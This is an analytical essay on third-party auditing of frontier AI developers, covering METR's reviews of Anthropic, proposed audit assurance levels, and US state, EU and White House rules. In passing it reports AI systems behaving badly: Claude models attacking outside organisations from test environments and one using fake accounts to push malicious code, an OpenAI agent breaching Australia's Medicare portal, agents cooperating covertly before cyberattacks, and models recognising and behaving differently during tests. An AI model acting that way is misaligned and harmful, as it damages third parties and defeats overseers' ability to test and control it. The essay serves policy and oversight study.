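A hypothetical example shows why a reviewer's reason for agreeing with a company matters. Suppose the company estimates a 5% chance that its model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a model is misaligned, and a 20% chance that the safeguards then fail. Its estimate of the overall risk is 0.1%. A reviewer who accepts only the first number can conclude only that the risk is at most 5%. If that number is 50% for the next model and the others stay the same, the company's estimate rises to 1% and the reviewer's upper limit to 50%.

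Limited capability is METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, and the one most likely to stop applying. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR could therefore struggle to tell when that reason no longer applies.

### A similar verdict in May

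An earlier METR review reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based the claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of the research itself. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public report of the model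 automating an important field.

Both reviews therefore endorsed a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. In May METR could replace the rejected parts with outside evidence, since anyone with access to a model can test how well it does research. That is much harder for the question in the October review, because a hospital's or a university's experience with a model is little evidence of whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch it misbehaving inside Anthropic.

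The May review also prompted corrections. METR published an updated version alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise its report.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making such reviews deeper and more regular. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Several of the paper's dozens of co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and could gain business if the idea is widely adopted.

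The proposal calls for auditors to judge a company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might check the flagship model while a riskier one runs internally. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Two components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, such as a model that behaves well in a chat and tools that let it act by itself. The public service might be secure while the servers that store the model are easy to break into.

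To make clear how far readers can rely on an audit, the proposal grades it on four levels:

| Level of assurance | Duration | What the auditor gets | What may still escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Deeper model access, test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
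| 3. High | Several years | Every system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends Level 1, in which the auditor mostly takes the company's word, for all frontier developers and Level 2 soon for the most advanced. It counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first Level 1 audits. In January 2026, the proposal estimated that Level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If investment started soon, Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year. Level 4 is meant to satisfy governments that distrust each other, such as the United States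 and China.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but the sums are small compared with the potential harms. A $1m audit is worth its price if it lowers the chance of a $10bn disaster by one in 10,000. That price is harder to justify for a small company whose model could do much less damage, which is a good reason to have more than one level of review.

### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and said Anthropic would start doing this without waiting for its competitors.

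Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

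METR's October review came from an earlier engagement without this access. For its November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that models from July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. With more information, METR could raise a more useful disagreement than a general complaint about weak evidence, because Anthropic is supposed to reconsider its precautions when such a threshold is crossed.

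### Why outsiders help

A frontier developer's safety staff may feel pressure to sign off early, as Boeing's representatives did, especially while competitors are releasing models. An outsider without shares in the company has less to lose from a delay.

Outside reviewers can also improve a company's own checks before they examine anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records to find the three attacks by Claude that it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, staff later came across records the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched hundreds of millions more records and found no other case as serious. It might have found the fourth incident without METR's involvement.

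An auditor that works with several developers can pass lessons from one to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No single company could have made that comparison. But competitors rarely share details privately, so much of what they learn from each other depends on what evaluators can publish.

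Audits could also give customers, investors and insurers a reason to believe a company's claims. Hospitals, for example, can't test a frontier model properly, and they shouldn't each have to try. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a credible audit could help a careful developer stand out from one that only claims to be careful. But if only careful companies pay for audits, the public is still exposed to the risks from the others.

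### Capture, redaction and leaks

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt their views. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026), a newsletter essay, argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can, Gyges argues, take back any power METR has over it.

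METR's record partly answers doubts about its independence. It has disclosed its ties and repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which captured reviewers don't usually do. But none of the METR reviews described here concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, so nobody yet knows how METR or the developer would act after such a finding.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests the usual remedies for conflicts of interest, such as barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditor and client. AVERI, which promotes audits, has itself taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, The Decoder reports. Rules on shares and job changes would help with these conflicts, but they wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending METR's access. Preventing that would require a right of access set by law or by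 a contract that the company can't cancel when it dislikes the findings.

Redaction is a more immediate problem. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

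Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, had warned of this about six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible. Other scientists could then check the reasoning, competitors could copy what works, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly. Cotra accepted that some redaction was unavoidable.

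Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help others do the same, but a company would give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. METR reduced that danger by negotiating the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. As a further safeguard, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes sending unredacted reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

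Every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information got out, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

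Keeping the evaluators on company equipment limits this risk, and giving six more people access adds little to it when the company already trusts its own staff with the same material. But a company that controls the computers could watch the evaluators work and learn what they plan to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends secure environments that prevent the auditor from removing secrets and the company from seeing the auditor's work. Anthropic and the British government have tried this technique, but only on small systems.

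### False reassurance

PIP's implants had a valid certificate throughout the fraud, and an AI audit could be just as misleading. "METR agrees that risk is low" is an accurate summary of the October review, but it leaves out nearly everything a cautious reader would need. The review also covers models as they stood in July, and a company might quote the summary to customers for a year while its products change every few weeks.

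*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every report state its level of assurance, what the auditor didn't examine, and which changes would make the findings out of date. Certificates would lapse automatically after a major change. These rules are sensible, but they depend on people reading more than the headline. It would help more if a Level 1 review didn't count as a pass or a certificate, since the auditor at that level has mostly relied on what the company said.

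The scope of an audit matters as much as the wording. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that attacked other organisations did so from test environments, so a careful audit of the products on sale could have missed the problem and given both companies a good report.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Even an independent auditor with full access needs tests that work. In an interview with Alan Rozenshtein for the legal website Lawfare, Brundage calls one difficulty with testing the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could cheat similarly, but a model might also behave differently during tests without anyone intending it to.

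Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, found in 2026 that models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. A good test result may therefore hold only for the kind of user the tester appeared to be. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of conversations with ordinary customers, but in only 0.1% of conversations with people who appear to be safety researchers. A tester who is obviously a researcher and runs 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of seeing no harm. For a tester who passes as a customer, the chance is below 1%. Running 5,000 conversations as an obvious researcher would estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely, but would not reveal the 1% rate for customers.

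Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in certain tests. But they disagreed about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

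Weak tests are a good reason to distrust a clean result, but they affect the developer's own checks just as much. Outsiders with deep access can try to correct for the problem by varying who the tester seems to be, comparing test results with records of real use, and looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is fully reliable, and most are impossible for someone with access only to the public product. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR team that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

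### Testing by governments

Government institutes avoid some of these problems. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on a developer's fees, and officials can test for weapons risks using information that a private firm shouldn't have. Their tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying mainly on governments, because they struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with new models, and because putting all oversight in one institution gives it a great deal of power. It proposes private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. This arrangement seems reasonable for examining a company's decisions and controls, which takes months of access and many people. But the government is the better examiner of whether a model could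 help build a biological weapon, because the test questions and answers may be dangerous to share.

Officials can also be less open than private reviewers. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. But outsiders can't tell what the government's approval of a model means unless the government publishes what it tests for and what counts as passing.

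## New audit rules for frontier AI developers

METR could examine Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic invited it. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and they don't begin until 2028. California and New York rely on developers to write their own safety rules and report their own accidents. The White House has persuaded six companies to promise to hire auditors, but it can't penalise a company that breaks its promise.

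### California and New York let developers write the rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained such a model and had revenue above $500m in the previous year.

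These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework". *California SB 53* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

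The law sets no minimum standard for the framework. For example, a company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose a developer is considering a rule that it will test every model for two extra weeks before release, and each delay would cost it $20m. If it adopts the rule and then breaks it, it risks a fine of up to $1m, whereas without the rule it can't be fined for skipping the extra tests.

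Publication reduces this problem. A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so customers and journalists can see whether the framework has become weaker. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But outsiders can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it. They mostly have to hope an employee will speak up, though the law protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

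New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100m on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended law in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the changes replaced much of the bill with text from California's law.

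Advocates had pushed for compulsory audits, but neither California nor New York kept that requirement in its law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they use third parties to assess risks. As in California, developers may decide how much to use them.

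New York is stricter in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states allow 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can fine developers up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one, while California's limit is $1m per violation. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers will pay for it.

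These fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that barely meets the $500m threshold, $1m is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. California legislators had cut SB 53's maximum from $10m, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The fines in both states apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for those that don't.

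The computing threshold may also go out of date, because a developer that learns to train equally capable models with less computing power could fall below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can make them.

### Illinois requires an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of it resembles the California and New York laws. It has the same thresholds and, like New York's law, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond both states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the requirement with laws that rely on the developer's own documents, including parts of the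 EU's AI Act.

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

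The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the law requires the developer to publish. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that says whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

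Illinois avoids the main weakness of New York City's law on hiring tools, which is that nobody knows how many employers need an audit. Large frontier developers must register with the state from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Anyone can then see which developers on the list have no audit report on their websites.

Skipping audits could also cost more than paying for them. The fine is up to $1m the first time and up to $3m each time after that, so a company that skipped three audits could owe $7m. At the prices *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated, three years of its Level 2 audits would cost about $3m or a little more. A developer that wants to save money would therefore do better to hire a cheap auditor than to skip the audit.

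The audit isn't limited to products on sale. It also covers how the developer manages risks from using its models internally.

### What an Illinois audit could miss

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, which mostly means following a framework that the developer wrote. A company with a weak framework can therefore get a good report. As at PIP, the auditor doesn't have to examine the product itself. The auditor may suggest improvements, but the law calls only for suggestions on how to comply better and doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

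The law requires the auditor to check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would probably look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but the law doesn't require the auditor to confirm that the company reported every incident.

State officials automatically receive only the redacted report, and if they ask to see the auditor's report, the developer may redact that too. The Illinois attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer over faults described in a passage the developer has redacted. The European Commission, by contrast, gets the full audit of each large online platform. Sending state officials the full report would fix the problem with little downside, since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports from public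 records requests.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat's ordinary system. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The law doesn't limit how long an auditor can stay with a client or provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the work. Restrictions on note-taking could make the work harder to repeat, because an auditor without notes may struggle to show how it reached a conclusion.

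Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants developed mainly for financial statements. These standards are good enough for checking whether a company held the safety meeting it promised or recorded who approved a release, but much less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to design AI tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

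A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. If a developer releases a model every two months, the audit comes after about six releases, too late to stop any of them. But a company's approval procedures change less often than its models, so correcting a fault that the auditor finds in those procedures in March could still affect the release in May.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

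The Illinois law doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether an auditor is competent. California has started with that problem. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes him referring to "concerns raised in recent incidents".

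SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what expertise and independence they need, and when they can lose their status. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An approved auditor may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

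On 24 August, legislators removed plans for a new state commission and state safety standards from the bill, and made clear that no developer has to undergo an audit. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed those changes but still called a California framework for auditors premature. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary and flexible framework.

Developers have one reason to get an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the audit will count as relevant evidence, though it won't settle the case. The benefit is hard to predict because a judge or jury could give the audit a lot of weight or almost none.

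The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law without registering. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors from the register. The agency told legislators that an earlier version of the register would cost $5m to $10m a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

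Legislators weakened one of the register's safeguards before passing the bill. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

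Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, but California has until the start of that year to write its criteria and another year to open its register. Illinois developers will probably have to choose their first auditors without much help from either.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California.

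### The EU code asks for outside tests of each model

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for evaluations of individual models instead of a yearly audit of the company. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, those that could create large-scale risks.

A developer that signs this chapter tests its model for each of these risks and must also have independent evaluators test it. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect the company's secrets. The developer can skip the independent tests for a given risk if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process.

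It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It should then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. By contrast, a face recognition company that needs a notified body has to wait until it finds one.

This exception is sensible if evaluators really are scarce, because without it a few busy ones could hold up every release in Europe. But the developer sets the terms it offers them. If it offers a low fee, two weeks of access and no right to publish, good evaluators may turn it down, and it can then report that it found nobody. The AI Office can question a developer about this, which would be easier if developers had to publish the terms they offered.

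### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

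1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

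The fourth layer is a good idea, and the state laws lack it. A board committee that hears directly from internal and external auditors might learn in time of doubts like those Boeing's assessors had about MCAS. The committee would still have to act on those doubts when a launch was worth billions.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. The text leaves open the possibility of making these measures law later.

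The accord also doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding critic or a firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from strict rules on who can offer them.

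The companies later agreed to deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each should have hired an outside auditor, formed its internal team and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

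Oddly, the auditors should be in place a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. This could help if the companies ask the auditors for advice on the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is then partly checking its own work. A clear advantage of early hiring is that it gives auditors a year to prepare before Illinois requires a full audit.

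### What Congress has considered

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The same month, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

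The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill released by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would require frontier AI developers to undergo audits by licensed organisations, which would judge whether the developers' frameworks, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The draft defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

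This is a much harder question than the one an Illinois auditor has to answer. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still fail this audit because the framework is too weak. The auditor would need to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe and the value of a new model, and two honest auditors could easily differ by a factor of ten on each. Suppose one puts the chance of a $100bn disaster at 1% and the model's benefits at $5bn, five times the expected loss of $1bn. If the other puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is $10bn, twice the benefits. Such an audit would produce a useful argument about risk, but licensing the auditor wouldn't make the estimates reliable.

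The draft also covers more companies, because it defines a frontier developer as one with revenue above $50m. It has a section on moving the regulation of AI development from the states to the federal government. If Congress passed that section with a strong audit duty, developers would face one demanding check instead of several different state ones. If Congress dropped the audit duty and kept the rest of the draft, Illinois's audits might never take place.

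The draft had not become law when the six companies signed the accord in September. If a federal law passes, Illinois will allow developers to comply with it instead of the state law, but only if it is equivalent and requires independent audits at least about as strict as the state's.

### A test case: the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

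The delay was therefore at least two months. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and it gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But this breach probably wasn't one. The definition, which New York and Illinois share, covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury.
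- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

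An agent that gets into a health database without hurting anyone fits none of the first three categories. It would fit the fourth only if it had also deceived OpenAI and clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights wouldn't count unless somebody was injured. California's legislators deliberately limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. This spares developers from reporting every minor fault, but it also excludes some near-misses, which aviation regulators use to learn about dangers before a crash.

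The draft federal bill has a better definition, which would count any loss of control of a frontier model or failure of its safety measures, even if no one was hurt. An agent breaking into a government portal without permission would almost certainly qualify.

Even if the breach had counted as a reportable incident, Australia might not have heard about it sooner. OpenAI would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the report would have been exempt from public records requests. The law lets officials share such reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation that the model attacked. A duty to warn the victim would be simpler and more useful, since the victim can fix the security flaw.

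By November, the known consequences for OpenAI were the prime minister's criticism and Australian plans for tougher AI rules. Other penalties may follow. If California's law had applied and OpenAI had broken it, the maximum fine would have been $1m per violation. OpenAI was reportedly raising money that autumn at a valuation of about $1.4tn.

The breach did little direct harm, so even full compensation would probably have been too small to make OpenAI more careful. The breach is worrying because the next agent might do something worse. A penalty for failing to contain a model would address that risk, and so would an auditor who checked the test environment beforehand, but California's law provides for neither unless the developer's own framework promises containment.

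### The rules side by side

Virginia's law is missing from this table because it only orders a study.

| Rule | Who checks | By what standard | With what access | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer | Its own framework | None for outsiders | The framework and a summary of each model's risk assessment | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The developer | Its own framework | None for outsiders | The same as in California | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
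| SB 315, Illinois (audits from January 2028) | An auditor that the developer chooses and pays | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted audit report | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | An auditor, if a company wants one | Criteria due by January 2028 | Whatever the company agrees to | The criteria and a register of auditors | The auditor can lose its approval or registration |
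| EU code of practice | The developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions | The code's rules for evaluating each large-scale risk | Enough to test the model | Summaries where they help to reduce risk | Under the AI Act, €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's own controls | Not specified | Nothing required | None |

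## How many people can audit AI

Illinois's audits begin in 2028. In *Column*, an opinion piece on an accounting website, Bramwell (2026) complained that the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist". The field is young, and in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) recalled that a discussion of AI auditing would have drawn about eight people ten years earlier. Thousands of people now work in what governments call AI assurance, but only some of them could do an audit, and even fewer could audit a frontier developer.

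### What an audit team has to know

An AI audit draws on at least four skills: testing models, examining an organisation's controls, knowing the field where people use the system, and knowing the law.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* separates tests of a system's behaviour from audits of its training, deployment and security. These are different jobs, and someone who can get a model to reveal a hidden hacking ability may not be able to tell whether the servers that store it are secure.

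Examining controls is closer to ordinary auditing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists things to check, including logging, incident response, protection of model weights, board oversight and the approvals a model needs before release. Accountants already know how to sample records and find out whether the person who signed a form had read it. Desai argues that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are needed, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

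For the hiring tool, somebody on the team should also know how hospitals recruit nurses, and somebody should know what counts as age discrimination.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports a stricter view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing roles.

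Chiodo's argument is probably too strict for the hiring tool. Noticing that all 20,000 test applications came from engineering firms takes less skill than building the tool, and in a company of 40 people one auditor can cover several roles. The argument is stronger for frontier developers, where a specialist in training methods could give a generalist a plausible answer that another specialist would see through. It also means that a count of auditors can mislead, because a team with ten lawyers and nobody who can test a model can't do the audit.

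### Certifiers under the AI Act

Only notified bodies may carry out outside assessments under the AI Act, according to *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The strictest count of auditors therefore includes only these bodies, which the EU lists in a public database called NANDO.

Europe has been slow to authorize independent AI auditors. In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German certification company, as the first body to assess biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026). Accreditation confirms that DEKRA is competent, but a member state still has to designate it before it can issue certificates, and many states were late in setting up the authority that does this.

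Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of medical device certifiers, thought a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. After the 2026 deal to postpone the duties, Team-NB complained in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that almost two years for setting up designation procedures had passed "largely unused". It also thought device certifiers might need a completely new designation for AI. Its members want the work of certifying AI, but they have also been through a similar process, which left them with a long backlog.

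Counting every company that certifies AI would give a much larger number. For example, TÜV SÜD sells manufacturers a voluntary check of their AI products against the Act. According to its announcement on PresseBox, the certificate doesn't replace the legal declaration or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE marking.

Other certifiers work with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. They check whether a company has a sound process for work such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility. A company can pass without anyone testing whether, for example, its hiring tool is fair. A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It should make weak certifiers easier to refuse, but the certification still covers the management system rather than the product.

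### The wider market, and the evaluators

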